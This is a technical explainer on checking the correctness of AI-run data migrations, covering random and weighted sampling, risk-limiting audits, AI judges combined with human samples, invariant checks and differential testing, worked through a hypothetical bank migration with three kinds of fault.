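The auditor must have chosen the records at random and independently. If the database stores records by branch, the first 3,000 may all come from one branch. Choosing files at random, rather than individual records, undermines independence because errors often cluster within a file, as they did in the documents that language models damaged in DELEGATE-52. Suppose an auditor reads 30 entries from each of 100 ledgers and finds no errors. If a failure always ruins a whole ledger, the 3,000 entries count as only 100 independent units, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3% instead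 of 0.1%. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors in 178 claims from an AI code-review system tested on eight cases, but declined to present the rule-of-three figure as an upper bound, partly because the claims could not count as independent trials.

Reviewers must also be able to recognise the errors. A reviewer who doesn't know that the closed branches wrote the month first will pass every wrong date in fault B, however carefully they read. If sensitivity is zero for fault B and perfect for the other faults, the chance that 3,000 records appear clean rises from 38% to 93%. Using an average sensitivity in 3/(*ns*) hides this problem. When sensitivity to a fault is zero, no number of clean records puts a limit on how common that fault is.

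An auditor can apply the result to records outside the sampled data only if the process is stable. A random sample of the finished database doesn't need this assumption, because it is drawn from all the records, even if the process changed halfway through. But a bank that checks the first million records and then switches to a new model has no statistical bound for the other nine million. The same is true if the records from closed branches come last. If reviewers find a wrong date and the agent rewrites the rule and reruns the conversion, the bank needs a new sample, because the new rule may have its own faults.

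Finally, an error rate is tolerable only if the harm those errors cause is tolerable too. The rule of three counts every wrong record equally, so its bound of 10,000 could mean 10,000 misspelt street names or 10,000 wrong balances. Fault C affects only 40 of the bank's records (0.0004%), far below any rate that a sample of 3,000 could rule out, but each of them shows a customer someone else's balance.

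## Sampling where errors are likely or costly

A simple random sample gives every record the same chance of selection, so reviewers spend most of their time on records that are almost certainly correct. An auditor who knows which records are likely to be wrong, or which would do serious harm if they were, can read more of those instead. This makes two of the bank's three faults much easier to find. But each design relies on knowledge from outside the sample and fails when that knowledge is wrong.

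### Sampling each group separately

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the records into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Fault B affects 3,000 of the 60,000 records from the bank's closed branches, or 5%. A random sample of 60 of those records takes two hours to read and has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong date (1 − 0.95^60). A simple random sample of the whole database would need about 10,000 records, or 333 hours of reading, for the same chance.

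The auditor can find the fault without suspecting the closed branches in advance. Suppose the bank divides its records into 50 strata by type of branch and reads 60 from each. The total is still 3,000 records, but if a fault affects 5% of any one stratum, the audit now has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. This helps only if the strata match the cause of the fault. If the bank grouped customers by surname, the wrong dates would be spread thinly across every stratum, and stratifying would not make them easier to find. Reviewers also have to recognise the wrong dates when they read them.

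Checking the same number of items from every group is better for finding a fault confined to one group, but it gives a less accurate estimate of the overall error rate when the groups differ in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, grouping the answers by how confident the model said it was. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group had the same sample size, and 2.46 points when sample sizes were proportional to group sizes.

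### Correcting for unequal chances

Suppose the bank reads 60 records from the closed branches and 2,940 from the other branches, and finds three wrong dates, all in the closed branches. Dividing 3 by 3,000 gives an error rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 wrong records. This estimate is too high, because a record from a closed branch was more than three times as likely to be in the sample as a record from any other branch.

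Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each error by the record's chance of selection. A record with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection stands for 1,000 records.

| Group | Records | Records read | Weight of each | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed branches | 60,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| All others | 9,940,000 | 2,940 | 3,381 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate of 3,000 is close to the true total of 3,240, but a single error found among the other records would have more than doubled it. Weighting works only if the auditor knows each record's chance of selection and every record has some chance, because it can't make up for records that could never have been selected.

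### Sampling in proportion to money

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that financial auditors often select accounts with probability proportional to their reported value. In effect, the auditor picks currency units at random from all the money in the bank and checks the account that holds each one.

Suppose the 40 accounts in fault C hold 1% of all balances. The chance that 300 randomly chosen units all miss them is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the audit has a 95% chance of selecting a swapped account. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives a formula of the same form for weighted samples of ballots. If wrong accounts hold a share *w* of the money, the number of draws needed to find one with probability *P* is

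*t* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *w*)

which comes to 299 here. A simple random sample of records would need about 720,000.

The smaller sample is enough only if the 40 affected accounts hold 1% of the bank's money, which requires their average balance to be 2,500 times the average across all 10 million accounts. If their balances were average, they would hold about 0.0004% of the money and the auditor would need about 750,000 draws. The bank may accept a lower chance of catching errors in small accounts, because a swap between two of them does less damage, but those customers may disagree. The auditor should weight the sample by the old balances, because a sample weighted by the new ones can never select an account whose balance a conversion error has set to zero.

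An AI model's estimates of how wrong each item is can reduce the number of checks needed. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simulated audits that estimate what share of a company's reported money is misstated. Sampling by value took fewer checks than uniform sampling, which in its plain form had to examine every transaction to reach the required precision. Sampling by value multiplied by AI score took even fewer when the scores were within 10% of the true misstatement. For scores of unknown quality, the paper samples by value alone and uses the scores only to adjust the estimate. The weight given to the scores falls towards zero if they prove unrelated to what people find.

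### Accepting or rejecting whole batches

In acceptance sampling, the auditor reads a few units from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on that sample. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories began publishing the theory for factory inspection in the 1920s. In their scheme, inspectors pass a batch if its sample contains no more than a set number of faulty units. Otherwise they check every unit in the batch and replace the faulty ones.

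Suppose the bank makes 1,000 batches of 10,000 records, reads 60 records from each and accepts a batch only if all 60 are correct. The reading takes 2,000 hours. If the bank groups records by branch, the closed branches fill six batches, each with a 95% chance of rejection. After the bank corrects the rejected batches, about 140 of the 3,000 wrong dates remain on average. But if the bank assigns records to batches at random, each batch contains about three wrong records, about 98% of the batches pass, and nearly all the errors remain.

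Dodge and Romig also calculated the highest average error rate that a plan can leave after inspection. Very bad batches rarely pass and very good ones contain few errors, so the worst case lies in between. For the bank's plan, it occurs when 1.6% of records are wrong. About 37% of batches then pass, and 0.6% of all records are still wrong after inspection. That would be 60,000 records, almost 19 times as many as the migration got wrong. The plan therefore protects the bank against very bad batches but doesn't usefully limit rare errors.

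### Sampling what a checker has passed

Lawyers searching millions of files for relevant documents often use software to sort them. They then read a random sample of the documents it set aside as irrelevant. Lawyers call this check an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate. An auditor can do the same with records that an automatic checker has passed.

When errors are rare, a checker can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of them. Suppose a checker flags 50,000 of the bank's records and reviewers confirm 1,000 errors among them. The reviewers then read 3,000 of the 9.95 million records that passed and find no errors. By the rule of three, the elusion rate is at most 0.1%, but that could still mean 9,950 errors among the records that passed. The checker would then have found only 1,000 of 10,950 errors, or 9%.

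### Sampling until the evidence suffices

An auditor who plans to read 3,000 records and finds one error may want to read more, which can undermine the result of an ordinary fixed-size sample. Suppose exactly 10,000 of the bank's records are wrong. Each random sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no errors, so an auditor who keeps drawing new samples until one is clean has a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts.

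Election officials use risk-limiting audits, which allow for repeated looks at the evidence, to check reported results. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how officials count randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the result. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

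The bank could test the claim that fewer than 0.1% of its records are wrong, with a risk limit of 5%. One method, which Shekhar and colleagues use for financial audits, treats the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that fewer than 0.1% of the records are wrong. With a moderate bet, each correct record multiplies the stake by 1.0005 and each wrong record halves it. If the error rate is really 0.1% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check the stake after every record and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

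If every record is correct, this takes about 6,000 records, and each error adds about 1,400 more. At the bank's true error rate, the average is about 11,000 records, or 360 hours. Betting the whole stake each time takes only 3,000 clean records, the same number the rule of three requires, but a single error reduces the stake to zero and ends the audit without a result.

The audit may also fail a migration that meets the standard. With the moderate bet, the stake tends to shrink when more than about 7,200 records are wrong, even though the bank would accept up to 10,000. Election officials can respond to a failed audit with a full count, but checking every bank record would take 185 years of one person's work. The bank's realistic alternative is to reject the migration, correct the rules and start again. Lindeman and Stark's method also needs a reliable paper trail. The bank's equivalent is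 the old database, which it must keep until the audit ends.

### Combining AI judgements with a human sample

AI models can judge every record at much lower cost than people, but their judgements may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random sample of human judgements to correct the bias:

estimated error rate = average of *f* over all records + average of (*y* − *f*) over the sample

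Here *f* is the AI's judgement of a record and *y* is a person's, with 1 for wrong and 0 for correct. Suppose the AI flags 4% of 100,000 customer notes as wrong. People read 1,000 notes chosen at random and find 32 errors, while the AI flagged 45 of the same notes. The AI overcounted by 1.3 percentage points in the sample, so the estimated error rate is 4% − 1.3% = 2.7%. The human sample alone would have given 3.2%, partly because it contained a larger share of flagged notes than the full set.

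The closer the AI's judgements are to people's, the smaller the sample needs to be. An AI that judges poorly doesn't bias the estimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed and can even make the estimate less precise.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, extend the idea to unequal sampling. Each record contributes

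*f* + (*R*/*π*)(*y* − *f*)

where *π* is the record's chance of selection and *R* is 1 if a person checks it and 0 otherwise. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to the AI's mistakes, and with equal chances it becomes prediction-powered inference. The method learns from earlier human labels which items are hard to predict, and sends more of those to people. It also uses the betting approach, so an auditor may stop whenever the estimate is precise enough.

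The table shows how many human labels Gao and colleagues needed for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with the best rival method.

| Data | What people judged | Best rival | Gao and colleagues | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two chatbot answers was better | About 1,100 | About 870 | 21% |
| AllSides | The political leaning of news articles | 566 | 483 | 15% |
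| Misinfo | Whether headlines were misinformation | 742 | 616 | 17% |

The comparison method also used AI scores, so these are not savings over human labels alone. Gao and colleagues estimated quantities between 52% and 62%, for which a 10-point interval is informative. An interval that wide would be useless for estimating the bank's error rate of 0.03%.

The method assumes that people label correctly, that the data come from a stable source and that every item has a fixed minimum chance of selection. It doesn't require accurate AI judges. In one simulation, three judges misread the same items, about 8% of the total, and the intervals still contained the true value at their stated rate.

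### Correcting for a judge's known errors

Another approach is to measure how often the AI judge errs and work backwards from the number of records it flags. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity and *a* its false alarm rate, the share of correct records that it flags. If it flags a share *q* of all records, the error rate is

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small set of outputs to estimate *s* and *a*, and the judge labels a much larger set. The test then uses a lower cutoff for the share of flagged outputs to allow for uncertainty in both estimates.

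Feng and colleagues tried the test on two collections of online comments and a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers. The test kept the chance of approving an unacceptable model near the intended 5%. With a good judge, it also rejected acceptable models less often than a test that used only the human labels. They report these error probabilities but not how many labels were saved. Prediction-powered inference usually did better, although it doesn't show whether a judge is missing errors or raising false alarms.

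The correction works badly when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the bank's wrong records and flags 1% of the correct ones. It flags about 103,000 records, of which only 2,916 are wrong. To estimate the false alarm rate, people check 1,000 correct records. If the judge happens to flag 11 of them instead of the expected 10, the formula gives a negative error rate. Under Feng and colleagues' condition, a judge with this sensitivity would improve on human labels alone at the bank's error rate only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about one correct record in 4,300. They also acknowledge that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

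Good judges are uncommon even when errors are frequent. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers on two benchmarks, giving 56 pairs on each. In an idealised calculation, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a simple random sample. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly correct, so a judge could score well while accepting many of the wrong ones. Similarly, a judge that passed every one of the bank's records would be 99.97% accurate but would find none of the errors.

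A judge that is too inaccurate to estimate the error rate may still help find errors. In the bank's example, 2.8% of the flagged records are wrong, so reading 105 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one error.

### Guarantees for cheap and strong models

If even AI checking is expensive, the bank can use a cascade, in which a cheap model handles the easy records and a stronger model handles the rest. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, a system for choosing which records go to each model. It starts with the records on which the cheap model is most confident and compares a random sample of its answers with the strong model's. If the evidence shows that they agree often enough, BARGAIN lowers the confidence threshold and samples again. It stops when it can no longer establish the required agreement, and sends everything below the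 last acceptable threshold to the strong model.

Zeighami and colleagues tested BARGAIN on eight datasets of 855 to 973,085 records. They required 90% agreement with the strong model and allowed a 10% chance of falling short. On four text tasks with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, one version avoided 11% to 59% of calls to the strong model, while an earlier method, SUPG, avoided 1.5% to 24%. On four datasets with older, specialised models, the same version of BARGAIN avoided 76% to 99.9% of calls.

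These savings are in calls to the strong model, not human labels. Zeighami and colleagues call the strong model the oracle, but the guarantee covers only agreement with it, so any mistake that both models make counts as a success. Agreement of 90% would also allow the models to disagree about a million of the bank's records. The 99.9% saving came from a dataset in which only one record in 1,000 belonged to the category of interest. A model that always answered "no" would have easily met the target there without finding anything.

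### Errors that give no warning sign

If a score doesn't flag wrong records, sampling by that score directs the audit away from them. Choi and colleagues warn that checking mostly low-confidence answers can underrepresent errors in confident ones. Fault A could easily be such a case, because the altered notes look normal. Disagreement between AI judges can also mislead, since judges that make the same mistake agree with each other. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, having people review the items judges disagreed on most was markedly worse than choosing items at random.

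Zeighami and colleagues tested a similar problem by relabelling 100 low-scoring records in an image dataset as members of the category the system was searching for. SUPG, which samples high-scoring records more heavily, missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the permitted failure rate was 10%. A version of BARGAIN that samples uniformly met its target throughout.

That protection can make the search useless. When Zeighami and colleagues required uniform sampling to find 90% of the rare images in the original dataset, only 0.1% of the images it returned were relevant, about the same share as in the whole dataset. They also proved that any method that favours high-scoring records and guarantees to find most of the true cases in any dataset must return many false alarms when true cases are rare. Another version of BARGAIN raised the relevant share to 97.8%, but its guarantee leaves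 out true cases in score ranges where they are sparse, and those could be the errors that matter most in an audit.

The usual remedy is to choose part of the sample at random, regardless of score. A very small random share isn't enough. If the bank gives each unsuspicious record a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, it reads about 100 of them. Even if those records contained all 3,240 errors, the audit would find none about 97% of the time. Otherwise, each error it found would count as 100,000, so the weighted estimate would be correct on average but almost always far from the true total.

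The table shows the downside of a larger random share when the bank can read 3,000 records in total. It assumes that the AI's scores never point to fault B and that reviewers recognise every error they read.

| Read at random | Chosen by AI score | Upper bound if the random part is clean | Chance of including fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 10,000 wrong records | 59% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 36% |
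| 600 | 2,400 | 50,000 | 16% |
| 300 | 2,700 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0 | 3,000 | None | 0% |

Halving the random share doubles the upper bound, so the bank should read only as many targeted records as it needs. It could read 60 records from the closed branches, check the accounts behind 300 currency units and choose the other 2,640 records at random. It would then have a 95% chance of reading at least one record with fault B and, if the swapped accounts are as large as assumed, a 95% chance of reading at least one with fault C. If the random records contained no errors, the upper bound would be about 11,400 wrong records, up from 10,000.

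Fault A would still have only about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. The altered notes aren't concentrated in any particular branch or in unusually large accounts, so the auditor has no basis for targeting them. To have a 95% chance of finding one by random sampling, the auditor would need to read about 150,000 records, which would take 5,000 hours.

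## Invariants: properties that must survive the change

An invariant is a property that must hold after a transformation if the transformation was correct. For example, each of the bank's rewritten notes must contain the same numbers as the old note. If someone can state such a property, a program can check all 10 million notes for it in minutes, which is faster than looking for altered notes by random sampling.

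Because a program checks every unit, the share of errors it misses depends only on the invariant's sensitivity, which is often close to one or zero for a given kind of fault. A comparison of numbers finds a changed digit no matter how rare such errors are, whereas people miss more errors when errors are rare. But if the comparison can't detect swapped balances, running it on every record still won't find them. If the invariant itself is right, a violation proves that something is wrong, but a pass rules out only the faults that would have violated it.

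Simple invariants are also quick to check. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of the system Amazon released as Deequ, which lets people write checks for a table much as programmers write tests for code. On a cluster of five machines, Deequ computed measures such as the number of records and the share of missing values for up to 120 million product records in about 40 seconds or less.

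### Counts and totals

The number of records is a weak invariant, but it can expose large losses. In *AptMQL-Bench*, Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026) converted 21 databases of linked tables for use in MongoDB, which stores nested documents. An older rule-based method they tested for comparison failed outright on six databases and silently dropped rows from seven others. The losses ranged from about three rows in a student club's database to 25.87% of the rows in a toxicology database. The method nests each row under the row it refers to, so it had nowhere to put a row that referred to a missing one.

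A count would also have exposed the loss that a user describes in *Current Migration Documentation for sqllite to postgresql*, a thread on the forum for Grafana, a monitoring tool. One unreadable timestamp stopped an entire table from loading, and the user ended up with no alert rules. The loading tool printed an error, but Grafana's interface showed none.

Record counts are less useful when a migration changes the structure of the data. Nguyen and colleagues' method can merge several tables into one collection and copy a row into several documents, so the number of records is supposed to change. The auditor then has to work out how many records each collection should contain.

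Column totals are slightly stronger. If one balance is wrong, the sum of all balances changes, but errors that offset each other leave it the same. Neither check catches any of the bank's three faults, because no record is missing, the altered notes and wrong birth dates don't affect any balance, and swapping balances doesn't change their sum. Totals for each branch would reveal swaps between accounts at different branches, but not swaps within a branch.

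### Keys and formats

Other invariants restrict individual values. A customer number must be unique, a required field can't be empty, and a date must exist in the calendar. Deequ has ready-made checks of this kind, including one for negative values in a column, which would have flagged Temporal's negative usage totals.

These checks test only whether a value is allowed. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product listed as blue. The entry passes because blue is a valid colour. The wrong dates in fault B pass for the same reason. Counting birthdays by month would hardly help either, because swapping days and months moves about as many birthdays into each month as out of it.

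### Comparing content that should not change

If the transformation should leave a field unchanged, the auditor can compare its old and new values. When the bank compares each account's balance in the two databases, all 40 records in fault C fail. The program has to match the balances by account number, because sorted lists of the balances alone would be identical.

10x Banking's *Database migration* describes how the company, which makes software for banks, moved 25 terabytes of data between two different kinds of database. While evaluating existing tools, its engineers found one that silently reduced the precision of some values. Counting records at every stage would not have revealed this, so they checked the data in three ways:

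- The old database computed a checksum for every value and exported it with the data. A checksum is a short code that almost always changes if the data change. The new database recomputed each checksum after the import. This showed that the values that arrived were intact, but not that every value had arrived.
- Both databases computed a checksum for each whole table, which would reveal missing rows.
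- A separate program read every row from both databases and compared every field, in case a bug in the checksum code had produced false matches.

Exact comparison worked because 10x Banking allowed no changes to the data in transit. The bank's migration deliberately rewrites notes and converts dates, so those fields would always differ. The bank could still copy everything unchanged first, verify the copy with checksums, and then rewrite the notes and convert the dates. Only that last step would need weaker checks.

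Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes a row-by-row comparison in its database migration service, although AWS's *Data validation task settings* shows that it is off by default. The comparison has several limits:

- Each table needs a primary key or another unique value that identifies each row.
- The service can't compare rows that change continuously during the check.
- It skips columns that the migration masks, for example to hide private data.
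- It doesn't support migrations that combine several databases into one.
- It stops once more than 10,000 records have failed or could not be compared, although a single-pass mode runs to the end.

The comparison also takes extra time and adds load to both databases. False alarms appear manageable. AWS observed about 100 a day across 153 tasks, or fewer than one a day for each task.

Some alarms require someone to decide what counts as an error. In an example from AWS, a value is 0.110106036 in one database and 0.110106044 in the other, which looks like rounding. Users can change how the AWS service compares a column, for instance by treating an invisible null character as a space. Each exception reduces false alarms, but the check then misses that kind of change even where it matters.

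### Relations between fields

An invariant can also link several fields. In one example from Schelter and colleagues, if a product is a T-shirt, its size must be S, M or L. The bank could require every customer's birth date to be earlier than the date they opened their account. Almost all the wrong dates in fault B would pass this check, because swapping the day and month moves a birth date by less than a year. If the bank also stores an identity number that contains the birth date, as some countries' numbers do, comparing the two would work better. It would expose every wrong date for customers who have such a number.

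For rewritten notes, the bank can require every number in the old note to appear just as often in the new one. This check catches all 200 records in fault A, because changing a repayment from 450 to 480 removes one number and adds another. It would miss a swap between two numbers, such as the amount and the day of the month it is due.

The check can also raise false alarms, for example when the model correctly writes 450 as "four hundred and fifty". If this happened in 1% of notes, the 200 real errors would be among about 100,000 false alarms, and reading all the flagged notes would take roughly 3,340 hours. The bank could convert number words to digits before comparing, or instruct the model to copy every number exactly as written. The second option slightly restricts how the notes can be worded but makes them much easier to audit.

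Suppose the old note reads "Customer does not agree to share data", and the model drops the word "not". The number of records, the balances, the dates and the numbers in the note are unchanged, so every check so far passes. The bank could count negative words, but that check would also flag a correct change from "did not agree" to "refused", and it would still miss "before" becoming "after", or "wife" becoming "mother". Numbers are easy to compare because a program can recognise them all, but nobody can list every word that might change a note's meaning.

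### Round trips

A round trip, the method behind DELEGATE-52, converts the output back and compares it with the source. In principle it can detect any lost information without a list of properties to check. But the auditor has to build and run a reverse conversion, and the edits must be reversible, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge. A round trip can't verify a migration that deliberately shortens notes, because the shorter notes omit part of the original.

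If a model returns a note unchanged and the reverse step also leaves it alone, the result is identical to the source and passes the round-trip check. The auditor therefore needs a separate check that the change took place, such as a search for dates still in the old format.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the agent that misread the closed branches' dates writes a second program to convert them back to text. The first program misread 03/04/1961 as 3 April, and the second writes that date with the day first, as 03/04/1961. The text matches the original, so the wrong date passes. The first program correctly converted 03/25/1961 to 25 March, but the second writes it as 25/03/1961, which doesn't match. In the closed branches, the round trip therefore flags only correctly converted dates. An auditor who dismissed these as false alarms would miss fault B, but investigating them would reveal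 that these branches wrote the month first.

The table shows how the checks perform on the bank's three faults and on the note that lost its "not".

| Check on every record | Fault A: altered notes | Fault B: wrong birth dates | Fault C: swapped balances | Lost "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total of all balances | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
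| Valid birth dates | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Each account's balance | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Numbers in each note | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Round trip of dates, using the same wrong rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Together they catch every record in faults A and C, but 3,000 of the 3,240 wrong records remain, an escape rate of 93%.

A round trip might catch the lost "not", but the model doing the reverse step could put the word back if the rest of the note implied it. Research on translation shows that round trips are unreliable for prose. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) summarises early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" translated back perfectly. Later studies found that round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences, and an auditor has to judge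 individual notes. In a study of 52 users, seeing a translation back into their own language made people more confident but didn't improve their translations. Back-translation was more useful to physicians, who caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with it than with automatic estimates of translation quality.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) measured how many errors a round trip can find. The researchers translated 3,000 English versions of passages in Pali, an ancient Indian language, back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording was missing. Reviewing the worst 20% would find 67.1% of the major errors. Of the passages reviewed, 23.2% would contain a major error, more than three times the share in the whole sample, which the researchers had deliberately filled with risky passages. A score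 that used no back-translation found slightly more of the major errors, 71.0%, and most were the same ones.

Even if this result carried over to the bank, the worst 20% would be 2 million notes, which would take about 67,000 hours to read. A round trip is much more useful for structured data, where the output should match the source exactly and a program can compare the two.

### Where invariants come from

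People who know the data can write invariants that aren't apparent from the data alone. Other invariants are already in the schema, the formal description of a database's tables, which may require keys to be unique or references to point to existing rows. 10x Banking turned off the reference rules during the import so that tables could load in any order, and restored them at the end.

The source data may not obey the schema. Oracle's NOVALIDATE option, for example, adds a key without checking existing rows, and AWS doesn't accept such a key for its comparison. The rows that disappeared in Nguyen and colleagues' tests likewise broke a rule about references that the conversion method relied on.

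Programs can also infer invariants from examples. Daikon, a widely used tool for finding invariants in software, modifies a program to record the values of its variables, runs the program's tests, generates possible relations between the variables, and discards any that the recorded values contradict (*Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning*). *Invalidator* (2023) counts 311 templates for these relations. One possible invariant is that *x* is never smaller than the absolute value of *y*.

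The surviving relations are only "likely invariants", because untested inputs might break them. In *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), Daikon generated 62 of them for the loops in a short search program, and most were invalid because the tests were incomplete.

Deequ suggests constraints for tables in a similar way. Schelter and colleagues ran it on 10% of the records in two datasets and tested its suggestions on the rest. Every suggestion held for a set of Reddit comments, but two failed for a set of Twitter users. Deequ had inferred that no two users had the same number of posts, but uniqueness in the remaining data was only 64%. It had also listed ten permitted languages and missed rare ones such as Hungarian. The second failure was useful because it led the researchers to inconsistent spellings such as "en-gb" and "en-GB".

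By the rule of three, a property that holds in 3,000 randomly chosen records could still raise 10,000 false alarms across the bank's data. A program can usually avoid this by examining the whole old database. It should not infer the rules from the new database, because a systematic error there could become one of the rules.

Inference could also expose fault B. If a program looked for patterns in the old birth dates branch by branch, it would find that the first number never exceeded 12 in the closed branches, while the second often did. It would miss this pattern if it examined all the branches together, because the other branches put the day first.

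### Invariants proposed by language models

Language models can propose rules based on what the columns mean. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) used agents to look for relations between columns in three datasets that already had a list of rules. It then tested how well the agents' rules detected violations in held-out data, measuring recall (the share of violations that the rules caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were real).

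| Relations | Model | Recall with the baseline method | Recall with the new method | Precision with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 equations in basketball statistics | GPT-5.6 | Already near the maximum | 100% | 100% |
| 13 logical rules in a dataset on anxiety | GPT-5.6 | 44.2% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 13 logical rules in a dataset on anxiety | Claude-5 | 44.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

For 17 inequalities in data about web pages, Claude-5's recall rose from 63.3% to 91.9%.

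Precision would probably be much lower in a migration, where errors are rarer. Even if a set of rules caught all the bank's wrong records and flagged just 0.1% of the correct ones, only about a quarter of the flagged records would be wrong.

In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), a model writes quality rules as code, which can check a large table without calling the model for every cell. The system's scores varied from 0.17 to 1.00 across ten datasets, and it beat ED2, an older error detector, on eight of them. *Auto-Test* (2025) instead learns constraints from large collections of tables and applies them to tables it has not seen.

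These systems look for errors within a single table, so they can flag defects inherited from the old data. A rule against impossible birth years would flag the year 19,653 in both Wix's old database and a faithful copy of it. An auditor can separate inherited defects from new ones by running each rule on both the old and the new data and investigating only records that pass in one and fail in the other. This also removes many false alarms, since a record that wrongly fails a bad rule usually does so in both versions.

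### Invariants in migrations run by agents

Nguyen and colleagues had coding agents carry out their preferred conversion of the 21 databases and checked the results in three passes. In the first pass, for every field in the new design, an agent paired queries on the old and new databases that should return identical results. This caught fields that an agent had planned to move but left behind. The second pass checked references between collections, for example that every review featured on a brand's page existed in the full collection of reviews.

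The first two passes relied on the new design, so neither could catch a column that the agent had left out of it. The third pass started from the old database. A fixed script looked for each column's likely destination and flagged every value that had no match there. By these checks, no data was lost from any of the 21 databases. The reviewer tracked time for 11 of the databases and estimated that designing and validating each one took about 27 minutes of human work, including about 14 minutes for the three passes.

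In the third pass, an agent decided whether each flag was a real loss or an intended change, and the reviewer saw only the flags it classed as real losses. The reviewer would therefore have missed any real loss that the agent classed as intended. Such mistakes are plausible, since *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that 25 of the 114 units that an Oracle migration agent had accepted were wrong or impossible to verify. A reviewer could reduce the risk by also reading a random sample of the flags that the agent dismissed.

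Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) describes a live migration in November 2026. The company, which makes software for running teams of AI agents, had an 87-gigabyte production database in a single SQLite file. Agents took one weekend to write the code for storing data in PostgreSQL, another database system. The team required every end-to-end test, which exercises the software as a user would, to pass on both systems. It also rehearsed the move on a restored copy of the production data, and copied 24 million rows three times in all. The copying tool listed every row that PostgreSQL rejected, which made those failures visible.

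The final copy passed its checks, and the company switched systems at 01:44. The first error came two minutes later. Log entries after the switch include a shortage of shared memory and a script that the agents had missed when they adapted the code. Comparing rows could not reveal either fault, because the copied data can be correct while the software that uses them fails. The log also mentions two gates that "fail open", meaning that they let work through when they break. An invariant check that fails this way looks the same as one that passed, so an auditor should confirm how many records each check examined as well as how many it flagged.

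## Differential testing: running old and new on the same inputs

Differential testing means running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The old version serves as the oracle, so nobody has to describe the correct output in advance. The method also works on software, where comparing rows of data doesn't help. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, reports that Google's engineers adopted it because hand-written test cases could no longer adequately cover the company's software.

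*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used the method on C compilers, which turn C code into machine instructions. It was much less work to give a randomly generated program to several compilers and look only at the cases where the results differed than to work out by hand what the program should print.

When several compilers disagree, the majority is probably right. The auditor of a migration usually has only two versions, so a difference doesn't show which one is wrong. When a new compiler is replacing an old one, McKeeman recommends flagging every result that differs from the old compiler's, even if the new result is correct, because customers may depend on the old behaviour.

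### Choosing the inputs

Comparing two programs exposes a fault only if an input triggers it. McKeeman ranks test programs for compilers in seven levels. Programs at the lowest level are random characters, which a compiler almost always rejects before most of its code has run. Programs at higher levels follow more of the language's rules. Those at the top level resemble real programs and print enough output for differences to show. Test inputs can also include settings. DIGITAL's first test with randomly chosen compiler options showed that one compiler could not compile its own files.

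Data are easier to audit this way than code, because the bank can run two converters on all 10 million records, whereas a ported program has too many possible inputs to test them all.

Agents usually repair their work until it agrees with the old version on some set of inputs, so agreement on those inputs is weak evidence that the two versions agree on others. Only held-out inputs, which the agent never saw or used, give a fair measure of how often the versions agree.

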